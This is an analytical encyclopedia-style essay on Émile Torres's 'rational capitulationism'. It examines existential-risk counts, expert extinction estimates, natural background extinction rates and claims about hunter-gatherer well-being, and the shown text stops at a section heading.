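# Rational capitulationism: the argument that technology endangers humanity and that more technology is still the safest course

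## What rational capitulationism says and where it came from

Rational capitulationism is the view that technology causes humanity's existential danger, that the outlook is bleak, and that developing more technology is still the least dangerous course. It began as a dispute inside transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to alter human beings radically. The philosopher Émile P. Torres named the view in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, a paper in the December 2009 issue of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Torres differed from most people who fear technology by wanting more of it, and from most people who want more of it by thinking it had served humanity badly.

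Torres published the paper under the pen name Philippe Verdoux. Torres, who then went by Phil Torres and has since become a critic of transhumanism, lists it in their curriculum vitae, and Verdoux's blog profile gives the same degrees and undergraduate prize. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to transhumanism, publishes the journal. On 28 December 2009 it also published a short companion essay, *Rational Capitulationism*, under the name Phil Torres, in which Torres refers to the journal article as "my recent paper".

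### The concepts behind the position

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". In 2002 he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct, for example if it survived for millions of years but could never develop beyond its present condition. For this reason Torres calls the definition "highly theory-dependent", since it rests on the assumption that a posthuman future would be desirable. The definition also covers intelligent life of any species that originates on Earth, so humans could be replaced by their own descendants or creations without this necessarily counting as a catastrophe.

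In the central argument, Torres considers only the likelihood of "self-annihilation", which is narrower than Bostrom's full definition. Under that definition, a permanent ban on altering people might count as a disaster just because it closed off the posthuman future, even if it made survival more likely.

Torres describes nearly all existential risks as technogenic, meaning that technology causes them. The term is narrower than "anthropogenic", which also covers risks that humans cause without technology. Torres is mainly concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which the literature of the time abbreviated as GNR and which included artificial intelligence under robotics. All of these technologies are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and destructive ends. For example, the methods of genetic medicine could also help someone build a pathogen.

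Transhumanism became a distinct school of thought in the 1980s, according to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, and by the 1990s it had its own publications and organisations. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded one of these, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998, and it was renamed Humanity+ in 2008. Torres divides the doctrine into a descriptive claim and a prescriptive one. The first is that present and foreseeable technologies will let us radically alter our world and ourselves, adding new capacities as well as strengthening old ones. The second is that we ought to hasten those technologies. Many critics of transhumanism accept the first claim but reject the second.

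The intended result is posthumans, whom Torres defined on the blog *Philosophical Fallibilism* in March 2010 as future beings who greatly exceed present-day people in healthspan, cognition and emotion. They could be humans merged with their machines or wholly synthetic beings, such as advanced AI systems.

Torres takes the terms "world-engineering" and "person-engineering" from the philosopher Mark Walker. World-engineering changes our surroundings, as a water-purification plant does. Person-engineering changes the human organism, either by improving an existing ability (sharper eyesight, or a drug that speeds up thought) or by adding a new one, such as navigating by echo or sensing magnetic fields. Torres's transhumanism includes both, while one of its rivals would permit only world-engineering.

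Progressionism, finally, is the belief that human life has improved over history as a whole. Torres follows the philosopher Michael Ruse in distinguishing this absolute progress from comparative progress, which is movement towards a limited goal. A memory drug that works better than its predecessor is comparative progress, and transhumanists could build nothing without progress of this kind. Torres denies only that such gains have added up to a better human condition over the whole of history.

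### How the position arose

Belief in progress was strong in the movement Torres was addressing. *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010) traces it to Enlightenment thinkers such as the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in his last book, published posthumously in 1795, that human perfectibility had no limit except how long the Earth would last. Torres found the same faith in living authors. Max More, a founder of the extropian branch of transhumanism, made "perpetual progress" one of its principles. The inventor Ray Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs of accelerating advance.

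By 2009 some transhumanists had begun to qualify their faith in progress. Bostrom proposed that they speak of "technological development" instead of progress, because greater capability does not by definition make things better. Hughes, who sat on the board of Humanity+, reports that in 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board rewrote the Transhumanist Declaration to acknowledge serious risks and added the remark that "not all change is progress". These changes did not settle whether a person could give up faith in progress entirely and remain a transhumanist. Simon Young, who had written a transhumanist manifesto, told Torres that a pessimistic transhumanist was "a contradiction in terms", and Torres set out to show that Young was wrong.

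Walker supplied the means. IAI's *Mark Alan Walker* lists him as a professor of philosophy at New Mexico State University, a director of the IEET and an editorial board member of the journal that published Torres's paper. His essay "Ship of Fools" appeared in the February 2009 issue of the online magazine *The Global Spiral*. Fight Aging!'s *Transhumanism at the Global Spiral* describes that issue as transhumanists' collective reply to conservative religious thinkers.

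Walker was answering the objection that transhumanism exposes us to needless risk. In an extract reprinted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he concedes that creating posthumans may be very dangerous but replies that it is "even more dangerous not to attempt it", because technological advance makes it highly probable that a human-only future will end in extinction. The New Atlantis, in a hostile commentary, summarised his argument that business as usual puts destructive power into more and more hands, that giving up the relevant knowledge would take draconian measures, and that transhumanism is the best of a bad set of options. First Things joked that the only way to save humanity was apparently to get rid of it. The joke has a serious point, since Walker's conclusion is reassuring only to someone who regards the survival of posthumans as a form of our own survival.

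Walker's defence requires only that the other courses be worse, not that technology has been good for us so far. That left room for a transhumanism that doesn't assume progress, which Torres began sketching on the blog within weeks. In *Four Kinds of Philosophical Fallibilism* (18 March 2009), Torres wrote that the historical and anthropological facts do not support belief in technological progress, but that we should still favour developing posthumans because they would be better able to control existential risks. Torres gave a reason for this in a post two days later. Society's stock of knowledge grows much faster than any individual's share of it, so people understand less and less of the technical system they depend on, and it may take enhanced minds to keep that system from destroying us. On 25 March Torres introduced the "existential risk singularity", a hypothetical point at which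 new existential risks arise faster than humans can comprehend or control them. The December paper added that reaching this point would virtually guarantee self-destruction.

On 5 April, in another post on *Philosophical Fallibilism*, Torres acknowledged that the argument for enhanced minds follows Walker. The blog announced the finished paper on 30 October, weeks before the issue's December date. In it Torres describes the work as "refining and elaborating" Walker's arguments and making explicit a position implicit in parts of the transhumanist literature. The comparison of options is therefore largely Walker's, to which Torres adds the sustained attack on progress.

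### The claims and the argument

The position consists of four claims:

1. The outlook is bleak: the probability that humanity will destroy itself has risen and will go on rising.
2. Technology is the main cause of that danger.
3. History shows no overall progress in human well-being.
4. We ought nevertheless to pursue enhancement technologies, along with technologies that alter the world around us.

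These claims are more independent than they look. Someone could accept the second and reject the third, believing that vaccines and fertilisers have greatly improved life but that nuclear weapons have put all of it in jeopardy. Torres supports the first two claims with counts of new risks and experts' estimates of extinction risk, and the third with the history of technology and the anthropology of hunter-gatherers.

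Much of the paper defends the thesis that the fourth claim is compatible with the other three. As a point of logic this is easy to grant. The first three describe our situation and how we came to be in it, and the fourth is advice about what to do next. A patient can believe that a botched operation caused the present illness and still need another operation. Young's charge of contradiction fails for that reason, but its failure gives nobody a reason to become a transhumanist. For that Torres offers a separate argument, with two premises:

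- **Premise 1.** The transhumanist programme would increase the likelihood of self-annihilation.
- **Premise 2.** The alternative programmes would almost certainly increase it more.
- **Conclusion.** Anyone who wants to keep the unavoidable increase as small as possible should choose the transhumanist programme over the available alternatives.

Torres considers three alternatives. *Broad relinquishment* means giving up whole fields of technology judged too dangerous; the computer scientist Bill Joy, for example, called for moratoria on nanotechnology. *Steady-as-she-goes* is Walker's name for continuing to engineer the world while forbidding the engineering of people, a policy that Torres attributes to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. *Comprehensive relinquishment*, which anarcho-primitivists advocate, means giving up large-scale technology and returning to living as hunter-gatherers.

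The argument compares likelihoods of self-annihilation. Let *r*₀ be the present likelihood, *r*(T) the likelihood under the transhumanist programme, and *r*(B), *r*(S) and *r*(C) the likelihoods under broad relinquishment, steady-as-she-goes and comprehensive relinquishment. Premise 1 is that *r*(T) > *r*₀. Premise 2 is that *r*(B), *r*(S) and *r*(C) are each greater than *r*(T). The conclusion is to pick the programme with the lowest likelihood, which is the transhumanist one.

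That ranking does not depend on Premise 1. If the transhumanist programme lowered the danger below its present level, it would still rank first, and by a wider margin. Premise 1 matters to the character of the position because few advocates of a programme would make such an admission. Torres holds that our chances have fallen whichever route we take, so staying at *r*₀, today's level of danger, is not an option.

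The recommendation therefore rests on Premise 2, which even a very small difference in risk would satisfy. If, hypothetically, the transhumanist programme carried a 40 per cent chance of annihilation and every rival carried 41 per cent, the argument would still hold, although hardly anyone could tell such figures apart in practice. The conclusion also depends on which rivals are listed, because Torres reaches it by "a simple process of elimination" and limits it to the alternatives specified. The advice would fail if the list omitted a safer programme.

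Torres defends Premise 2 mainly by arguing that bans would drive dangerous research underground, and adds that enhanced minds might handle the dangers better than ours. Against comprehensive relinquishment, the primitivist programme, Torres instead objects that the planet could not feed its present population by hunting and gathering, and that causing suffering on that scale would be "too morally repugnant". This is a strong moral reason to reject the programme, but it does not show that the programme would make extinction more likely, as Premise 2 asserts.

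### The name, and how firmly Torres held the view

Torres chose the name "for lack of a better term" and did not explain it, but both words suit the argument. It is a capitulation because its supporters accept the pessimist's diagnosis that technology has brought us to this point, that we have "crossed the Rubicon", and that no available course is safe. Torres calls transhumanism "the safest unsafe passage into the future". The position is rational because its supporters choose transhumanism by comparing the dangers of the options. If they found another programme less dangerous, they would have to support that one instead, however attractive the posthuman future seemed.

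The companion essay is more guarded than the paper. Torres adopts the position "tentatively" there, describes the arguments as "incipient", and admits to having sometimes stated them more definitively than they deserved. Torres also calls the existential risk singularity "highly speculative", and concedes in a note to having concentrated on the creation of new risks and set aside possible defences, which might grow just as fast. This caution fits the view, which Torres had already leaned towards in *Four Kinds of Philosophical Fallibilism*, that any given belief one holds is very likely false.

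Torres's reason for rejecting the alternatives also changes. In the essay, Torres finds it "entirely implausible" that the world could relinquish a whole domain of emerging technology or impose a blanket moratorium on person-engineering, whereas transhumanism is merely difficult to implement. This is an objection about feasibility, but premise 2 is about danger, and a ban that nobody could enforce might simply achieve nothing. Torres therefore needs to add that trying and failing to impose such a ban would be dangerous, and the paper's warning about underground research is meant to supply that claim.

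Torres describes the resulting attitude as "theoretical pessimism" combined with "practical optimism", meaning low expectations of (post)human survival but enthusiasm for doing everything possible to improve the odds. Hughes, writing in March 2010, welcomed the criticism of progress and likened Torres to those on the contemporary left who argue for equality on moral grounds, without Marx's confidence that history is on their side. But he found the position uninspiring, "not something that stirs men's souls", and said it reminded him of the managerial centrism of social democrats. He did not dispute that the alternatives were more dangerous.

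## The claim that technology is the main source of existential danger

Rational capitulationism starts from the claim that technology has put humanity in more danger than it faced before, and that the danger is still growing. Torres supports this with two measures, the number of kinds of existential risk and the probability that one will occur. Both measures support the claim less strongly than Torres thinks, but there is good evidence that technology causes most of the danger, because later work on natural extinction supplied a comparison that the 2009 paper lacked.

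### The count from 1 to 23

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century except a comet or asteroid large enough to destroy the species, and he listed the risks he could foresee. From this, Torres counts one or two kinds of risk before 1945 and 23 on Bostrom's list. Torres measures the increase over the century ending in 2045, when Kurzweil expected the revolution in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) to culminate. On these figures, technology multiplies the number of kinds of existential risk by between 12 and 23 in a hundred years.

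Bostrom sorts the entries into four groups. Eleven are "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. Five are "crunches", in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman. Four are "shrieks", in which a posthuman world arises but achieves only a tiny part of what would be desirable. Three are "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

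Each group includes an entry called "something unforeseen", so four of the 23 name no particular risk. Technology does not cause three of the other 19 (natural disease, asteroid impacts and attack by extraterrestrials), and it is doubtful whether it would cause a fourth, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. One of the remaining 15 is "technological arrest", the possibility that humanity never builds what a posthuman future requires, which is a danger of too little technology. The list also divides risks unevenly. Bostrom lists nanotechnology twice as a cause of extinction, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents, but nuclear war only once, although it could also start either way.

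By the same standard, the figure for the period before 1945 is too low. The list of 23 includes natural disease, which existed before 1945. Bostrom also left out six natural hazards that he thought too unlikely to end humanity: supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, exploding or merging black holes, and outbursts from the centre of the galaxy. Yet he kept attack by extraterrestrials, which he considered highly unlikely in the near future.

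Torres's argument concerns self-annihilation, so a narrower count would fit it better. If we count only the 11 bangs and drop the catch-all and the simulation, two natural risks and seven technological ones remain, so the total has risen from two to nine. If we then treat nanotechnology as one entry and restore the six omitted natural hazards, the total has risen from eight to 14. The same source can therefore yield a total that has less than doubled or one that has grown 23-fold, depending on which risks we include and how we group them.

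Coverage of a recent health assessment shows how easily such totals can mislead. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* identified 17 threats, among them obesity, poor education and nuclear war. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100, and that climate breakdown could do so later. *Eksperter med dyster dommedagsmelding* (Christensen, 2026), a Danish newspaper article on what appears to be the same assessment, says that all 17 could wipe out humanity.

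The number of recognized existential risks can also rise because people become aware of more of them. Supervolcanoes threatened people long before anyone had the concept. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but the people deciding could not be sure. Judging risk by what people know at the time is sensible when making decisions, but it means that we can lengthen the list just by thinking of something new.

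Bostrom has a better argument for the same conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the total. He ranked the entries in each group roughly by probability and observed that human activity produces the top risks in all four. Critics could dispute the ranking, but merging or splitting the lower entries would not overturn it.

### Types and tokens

In the companion essay, Torres points out that counting existential risks is also difficult because the phrase "existential risk" can refer to a type of risk or to a token, meaning a particular instance of that type. An engineered pandemic is a type, and each laboratory or person capable of starting one is a token. If the tokens multiplied, humanity would be in more danger even if the number of types stayed the same.

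The December paper quotes Joy's warning that GNR technologies put accidents and abuses within reach of individuals and small groups, who would not need large facilities or rare materials. Suppose that *n* people can each build a lethal pathogen, and that each independently has a probability *p* of releasing it in a given year. The probability of at least one release that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk of a release is about 0.1 per cent with a hundred such people and about 9.5 per cent with 10,000.

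This links technology to danger more convincingly than the growth in types does. The link also holds when the number of tokens falls, as when a government dismantles warheads and so removes tokens of nuclear risk but leaves the type in place. Torres admits that the relation between the number of risks and the likelihood of disaster is contingent, and turns to experts' estimates for "a more robust argument".

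### Four estimates on a common scale

Torres cites four estimates and sees in them a "fairly unequivocal upward trajectory". They concern different events over different periods.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between 33 and 50 per cent, according to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, thinks that even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States probably would not cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration that one nuclear war in a thousand would. Kennedy's odds then imply a risk of extinction of between 0.03 and 0.05 per cent in 1962.

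The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. If the risk is constant, that is about 7 per cent per century (1 − 0.7^(1/5)). Leslie relied partly on the doomsday argument, according to which our position among all the humans who will ever live is evidence that vastly many more are unlikely to follow. That argument has no premise about technology, so the estimate is not evidence that technology is the source of the danger to the extent that it rests on the argument.

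In Torres's account, Bostrom puts the chance of self-annihilation in the next 100 years at no lower than 25 per cent. Bostrom's figure was for existential disaster, which includes the crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and he later specified that it had "no time limit". Converting it to a rate requires choosing a period. Spread evenly over a thousand years, for example, it would be less than 3 per cent a century.

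The highest figure, 50 per cent, is from the astronomer Martin Rees, who was writing in *Our Final Hour* about whether our present civilisation will survive this century. Human beings could outlive that civilisation, but Torres and Bostrom both present the figure as the chance that intelligent life, or humanity, will not survive the century. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, still describes it as even odds that we survive.

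| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance per century at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: 33–50% | Nuclear war | The 1962 crisis | None can be derived |
| Leslie: 30% | Humanity fails to survive | 500 years | About 7% |
| Bostrom: at least 25% | Existential disaster | No limit | None can be derived |
| Rees: 50% | Present civilisation fails to survive | This century | About 50% |

Only two of the four estimates give a rate per century, and those two concern different outcomes. Leslie and Rees published within a decade of each other, so the gap between 7 and 50 per cent mostly reflects a disagreement between them rather than an increase in danger. Even taken at face value, the figures fall before they rise. Torres, following Bostrom, also acknowledges that publication bias may skew the estimates, because scholars who consider the threat severe are more likely to write books about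 it.

### The existential risk singularity

Torres nevertheless projects the supposed trend forward to the existential risk singularity, and offers two arguments for it.

The inductive argument is that the number and probability of existential risks have been rising since 1945, so they will keep rising. It relies on the count of risks and the probability estimates above. The count gives totals at only two dates, which is not enough to tell whether growth is exponential, steady or a single jump. The later total is also partly a forecast, because it includes technologies that nobody had built when Bostrom made the list. The probability estimates show no trend that could be projected forward.

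Torres's deductive argument runs as follows:

- **Premise 1.** The gravest existential risks derive most significantly from GNR technologies.
- **Premise 2.** According to transhumanists, GNR technologies are developing at an exponential rate.
- **Conclusion.** The gravest existential risks are also growing at an exponential rate.

This argument is invalid, because both premises could be true and the conclusion false. All deaths in plane crashes derive from aviation, but exponential growth in air travel would not imply exponential growth in deaths, since aircraft might become safer as quickly as flights multiplied. Let technology grow as *T* = *e*^(*gt*) and let the risk be *R* = *f*(*T*). The premises imply that *T* grows exponentially and that *R* depends on *T*, but they don't determine *f*. If *R* is proportional to *T*, it grows exponentially. If *R* is proportional to the logarithm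 of *T*, it grows by the same amount each year, and if *f* levels off, the risk stops growing.

So the argument needs a third premise, that risk grows in proportion to technology. Torres believes something like this because the technologies are dual use. Kurzweil holds that the benefits of GNR technologies are expanding exponentially, and Torres asks why the dangers should not expand too, since they have the same origin. But protection is one of the benefits. Suppose risk is proportional to destructive capability divided by protective capability. If both double every ten years, the risk stays constant, but if protective capability takes 20 years to double while destructive capability still takes ten, the risk doubles every 20 years.

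A constant risk of catastrophe of 0.01 per cent a year adds up to about 1 per cent over a century. If the risk started at that level but doubled every ten years, it would reach about 10 per cent a year by the end of the century, and the chance of a catastrophe during the century would be roughly three in four.

Torres concedes that defences might grow just as fast as the risks, and so in effect doubts that risk must grow in proportion to technology. The essay gives the example of a nanotechnological immune system that could stop self-replicating machines from consuming the biosphere. The concession is hard to reconcile with a note in the December paper, where Torres maintains that the world will not get any safer even with strategies for reducing risk. If risks were growing faster than every defence, that would also count against Torres's own remedy, which is to speed up the same technologies.

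Showing that defences will lag requires looking at particular technologies, as Bostrom did to some extent in 2002. He thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it. He also cited Australian researchers who, while trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. These cases make it plausible that attack will outpace defence for a time in some fields, but they are far from establishing a general law that danger grows exponentially.

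### The natural background rate

Technology could be the main source of existential danger even if all these arguments fail. It only has to be more dangerous than the other sources, and the evidence on those sources has improved since 2009.

The philosopher Toby Ord explained the basic reasoning in an interview, AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would have been about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1 per cent a century.

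Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this into a formal bound. They worked from how long humanity has survived rather than adding up the probabilities of known hazards, because survival time also reflects unknown ones. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, under which the probability of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*), and asked how high μ could be before our survival became extremely unlikely. At a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would last 200,000 years only one time in a million, so they treated any higher rate as almost certainly wrong. Rejecting only rates that give our survival less than a one in ten chance lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same threshold to the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits come to about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, and the true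 rate could be lower still.

One difficulty is that anyone doing this calculation would find that their ancestors had survived, however dangerous nature was. Bostrom raised the problem in 2002 and said that the methods for solving it did not yet exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways in which early humans might have become capable of studying their own history. If that ability could arise by chance at any time, correcting for this problem raises the strictest limit by a factor of only about 1.2. In a very dangerous world, the few lineages that survived to produce scientists would have done so unusually early, and would look back on a shorter past than ours.

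The bound fails only if humans need a roughly fixed time, close to the full 200,000 years, to produce scientists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The fossil record also fits the bound. Estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the limit, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

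Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that we can learn little about modern civilisation from this record. A society that depends on electricity and world trade may be much more vulnerable to a solar storm or a volcanic eruption than hunter-gatherers were, and Baum argues that its collapse could be comparable in importance to extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that their bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. As an exception, they give a small asteroid impact that someone mistakes for an attack, leading to nuclear retaliation. The objection weakens their argument more than Torres's, because if a natural hazard has become deadlier through our dependence on machines, technology is part of the cause.

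A low natural risk does not show that the technological risk is high. Baum illustrates the usual contrast between the two with a rule for events that have never happened. After *n* years without such an event, the rule sets its yearly probability at 1/(3*n*). This gives about two in a million for 200,000 years of human survival, and about four in a thousand for the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to 2022. The second figure is higher only because the record is shorter. A short record does not rule out a high risk, but it is not evidence of one either, and the rule would give the same figure for any other invention of 1945.

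However, technology only has to pose a risk above a fraction of 1 per cent a century to be the greater danger. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, Kennedy's odds alone put the risk for 1962 at more than four times the strictest annual limit on natural risk.

### Later estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6 and the risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000. The online profile *Toby Ord* lists his figures by source: 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are judgements, and Ord asks readers to take from them only "the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Like Bostrom's 25 per cent, his total has been misreported as the chance of extinction. The headline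 of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) makes this mistake, although the text correctly describes the figure as the chance of existential catastrophe.

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, produced a broader set of forecasts. Its participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent among specialists and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The estimates differ widely, but both support Torres on the source of the danger. Under the one-in-ten threshold, natural risk over those 78 years is less than 0.1 per cent, so about nine-tenths of even the superforecasters' figure must come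 from non-natural sources.

Most of the newer surveys concern AI alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The 1,321 researchers who answered one question gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The audience's mean was 50.5 per cent, but its members had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 per cent for AI researchers asked about the next 100 years, and individual estimates from almost zero to 99.9 per cent. It adds that many experts name no period and mean different things by "doom", the same faults as in Torres's four estimates.

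In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers are not based on data and make a guess look scientific. The objection is fair, but a guess by someone who works on the problem still carries some information. Worry is also widespread in the field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

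Better data on the present might not bring the two sides much closer. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI differ over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over current facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, holds that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, while Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, holds that an existential failure leaves no second chance. They disagree about how well protection will keep up with danger, which is the premise missing from Torres's deductive argument.

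The later figures don't show a steady upward trend either. Four years on, Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk from climate change was falling and the risk of nuclear war had increased, with no single direction overall. Torres (2026) remains more pessimistic, writing in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that the global predicament has only worsened since about 2017 and that the decline appears to be accelerating. The same essay describes an "existential mood", a public mood that arises from shared assumptions about whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. A darker mood may well be justified, but it would produce gloomier estimates even if the danger had not changed.

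### Survival without technology

Bostrom agrees that technology generates the greatest risks, but thinks we should not blame it for them. He argues that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil", whereas with it we have some chance. The chances would be nil because, by his definition, a humanity that never developed a technological civilisation would already have suffered an existential disaster, technological arrest, by failing to realise its potential. The claim doesn't imply anything about how long people without technology would survive.

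On that question, the natural record is fairly encouraging. At an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would last 870,000 years on average. If the superforecasters' 1 per cent risk by 2100 continued at the same rate indefinitely, the average would be just under 8,000 years. So someone who cares only about avoiding annihilation, as in Torres's framing of the central argument, cannot rely on Bostrom's "nil".

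A factual version of his point concerns much longer periods. Baum notes that Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years, and over that time hunter-gatherers would probably face an asteroid impact or a series of eruptions that they could not survive. A technological society might deflect the asteroid and might eventually settle elsewhere. But it would first have to survive the dangers it creates, and it could not do so for long unless the risk fell well below Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century.

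## The claim that technology has not made human life better overall

Rational capitulationists hold that human well-being has not improved overall through history. The argument from existential risk is partly meant to support this, since a species in growing danger of destroying itself is hardly making progress. Torres also argues that writers who credit technology with solving problems leave out the problems it creates, and that people were healthier and had more leisure before they took up farming.

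Torres accepts comparative progress towards limited goals and denies only absolute progress. Comparative gains can leave life no better overall without making it worse, and in the companion essay Torres accepts that a history without progress may be neutral. Life could also deteriorate for thousands of years and then improve beyond its starting point. The evidence on health fits this pattern best. It refutes the idea of steady improvement, but it also counts against the claim that we are no better off than our remote ancestors.

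### The problems technology creates

Torres argues that progressionists look at the treatment of human problems and neglect their causes, so they see a long series of solutions arriving ever faster. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to halting heart disease, cancer and other degenerative diseases, which he says cause about 90 per cent of deaths in our society. Torres replies that most of these are "diseases of civilization", and that curing them would only return us to an earlier state of good health. The companion essay makes the same point about filters for polluted drinking water. They would be a good thing, but our ancestors drank water free of toxins without having to manufacture anything.

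In this account, new problems have four sources. One is dual use, as when the knowledge that lets engineers build useful nanomachines also lets someone build destructive ones. Another is unintended consequences. Early supporters of the petrol car argued that it would reduce pollution by ridding the streets of horse manure. Companies also manufacture needs by inventing a device and then persuading people that they cannot do without it. Bottled water in a city with clean tap water would be an example, though Torres names no product here. Finally, an invention may require a whole supporting system before it works. The historian Melvin Kranzberg reversed the proverb to describe this: "Invention is the mother of necessity." Thomas Edison's light bulb, for example, was of little use until engineers designed and built a network to generate and distribute electricity.

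Torres's most developed example is "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes the biosphere. Kurzweil discusses countering it with "blue goo", an army of police nanomachines. Torres expects that transhumanists would hail blue goo as a great stride forward if it worked. But grey goo doesn't exist yet, so we are currently safe from it without paying for a defence. A perfect defence would leave us about as safe as we are now, but with more to worry about and an expensive, energy-hungry system to maintain.

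Let *R* be the danger we already face, *G* the danger that grey goo adds, and *e* the fraction of *G* that the defence removes. The total danger is then *R* + (1 − *e*)*G*, which cannot fall below *R*. Suppose that *R* is 1 per cent a century, that grey goo raises the total to 5 per cent, and that the defence, blue goo, brings it back to 1 per cent. Technology would then have cut the danger by four-fifths since the invention of grey goo, but the danger would be the same as it was before that invention.

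This is a sound criticism of how people write history, but a weaker argument that technology has done no good. The calculation covers only safety and omits the benefits people wanted from nanotechnology, such as better medicines. It also assumes that the police machines protect only against grey goo. And if restoring an earlier level of safety is not progress, neither is enhancing human beings only to control dangers that technology has created.

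A full account would include both the problems technology creates and the problems it solves that existed before it. Suppose a society starts with 100 problems. Technology solves 40 of them, creates 80 more and solves 60 of those. A writer who counts only solutions will report 100 successes, although the number of problems has fallen only from 100 to 80. If technology had solved only ten of the original problems, the writer would still report 70 successes, but people would now have 110 problems. Torres is right that the count of successes is misleading in both cases. To tell which case resembles ours, we would need to know how many of the original problems technology has solved and how serious they were.

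In the paper, Torres writes that technology itself caused "a significant proportion" of the problems it has solved. In the companion essay, published the same month, Torres writes "a significant majority", but neither text contains a count. The anthropological argument is therefore the more important of the two, because it compares how people lived before and after.

### What Cohen and Sahlins claimed

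Kurzweil describes most people's lives a couple of centuries ago as short, brutish and full of disease. Torres accuses Kurzweil of attacking a straw man, since nobody proposes a return to early modern Europe, and anarcho-primitivists want to live as people did before farming. Torres also accuses him of generalising hastily, by measuring the improvement since a particularly bad period and assuming that the same trend runs back through all of history.

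The second charge also applies to later optimists. In *Techno-Optimism*, a philosophical analysis of the belief that technology helps good prevail over bad, Danaher suggests that Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) may be the model defence of optimism about the present. Pinker finds large gains in life expectancy, child survival, wealth and much else, but only over the past 250 to 300 years. Those gains could be real but only make up for earlier losses.

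For evidence of such losses, Torres relies mainly on the anthropologist Mark Cohen's *Health and the Rise of Civilization* (1989). Cohen combined signs of disease in ancient skeletons, inferences from how infections spread today, and studies of living hunter-gatherers. He concluded that health declined after people domesticated plants and animals and settled in one place. He suggested that the city-dwellers of Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-nourished, most diseased and shortest-lived people in history. In Torres's summary, the decline lasted more or less until the middle of the twentieth century, and the recovery since then has largely benefited the affluent citizens of the industrialised West.

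The claim about leisure goes back to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who in the 1960s called hunter-gatherers the "original affluent society". People can be affluent by wanting little as well as by producing a great deal, and Sahlins argued that hunter-gatherers were affluent because they had modest needs and could meet them with modest effort. Torres adds that their lives were egalitarian and low in social stress. Leisure leaves less evidence than health does, and it is difficult to compare across such different societies because the result depends on whether we count only the time people spend finding food or also the time they spend preparing it, making tools and carrying water.

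### Reading the skeletons

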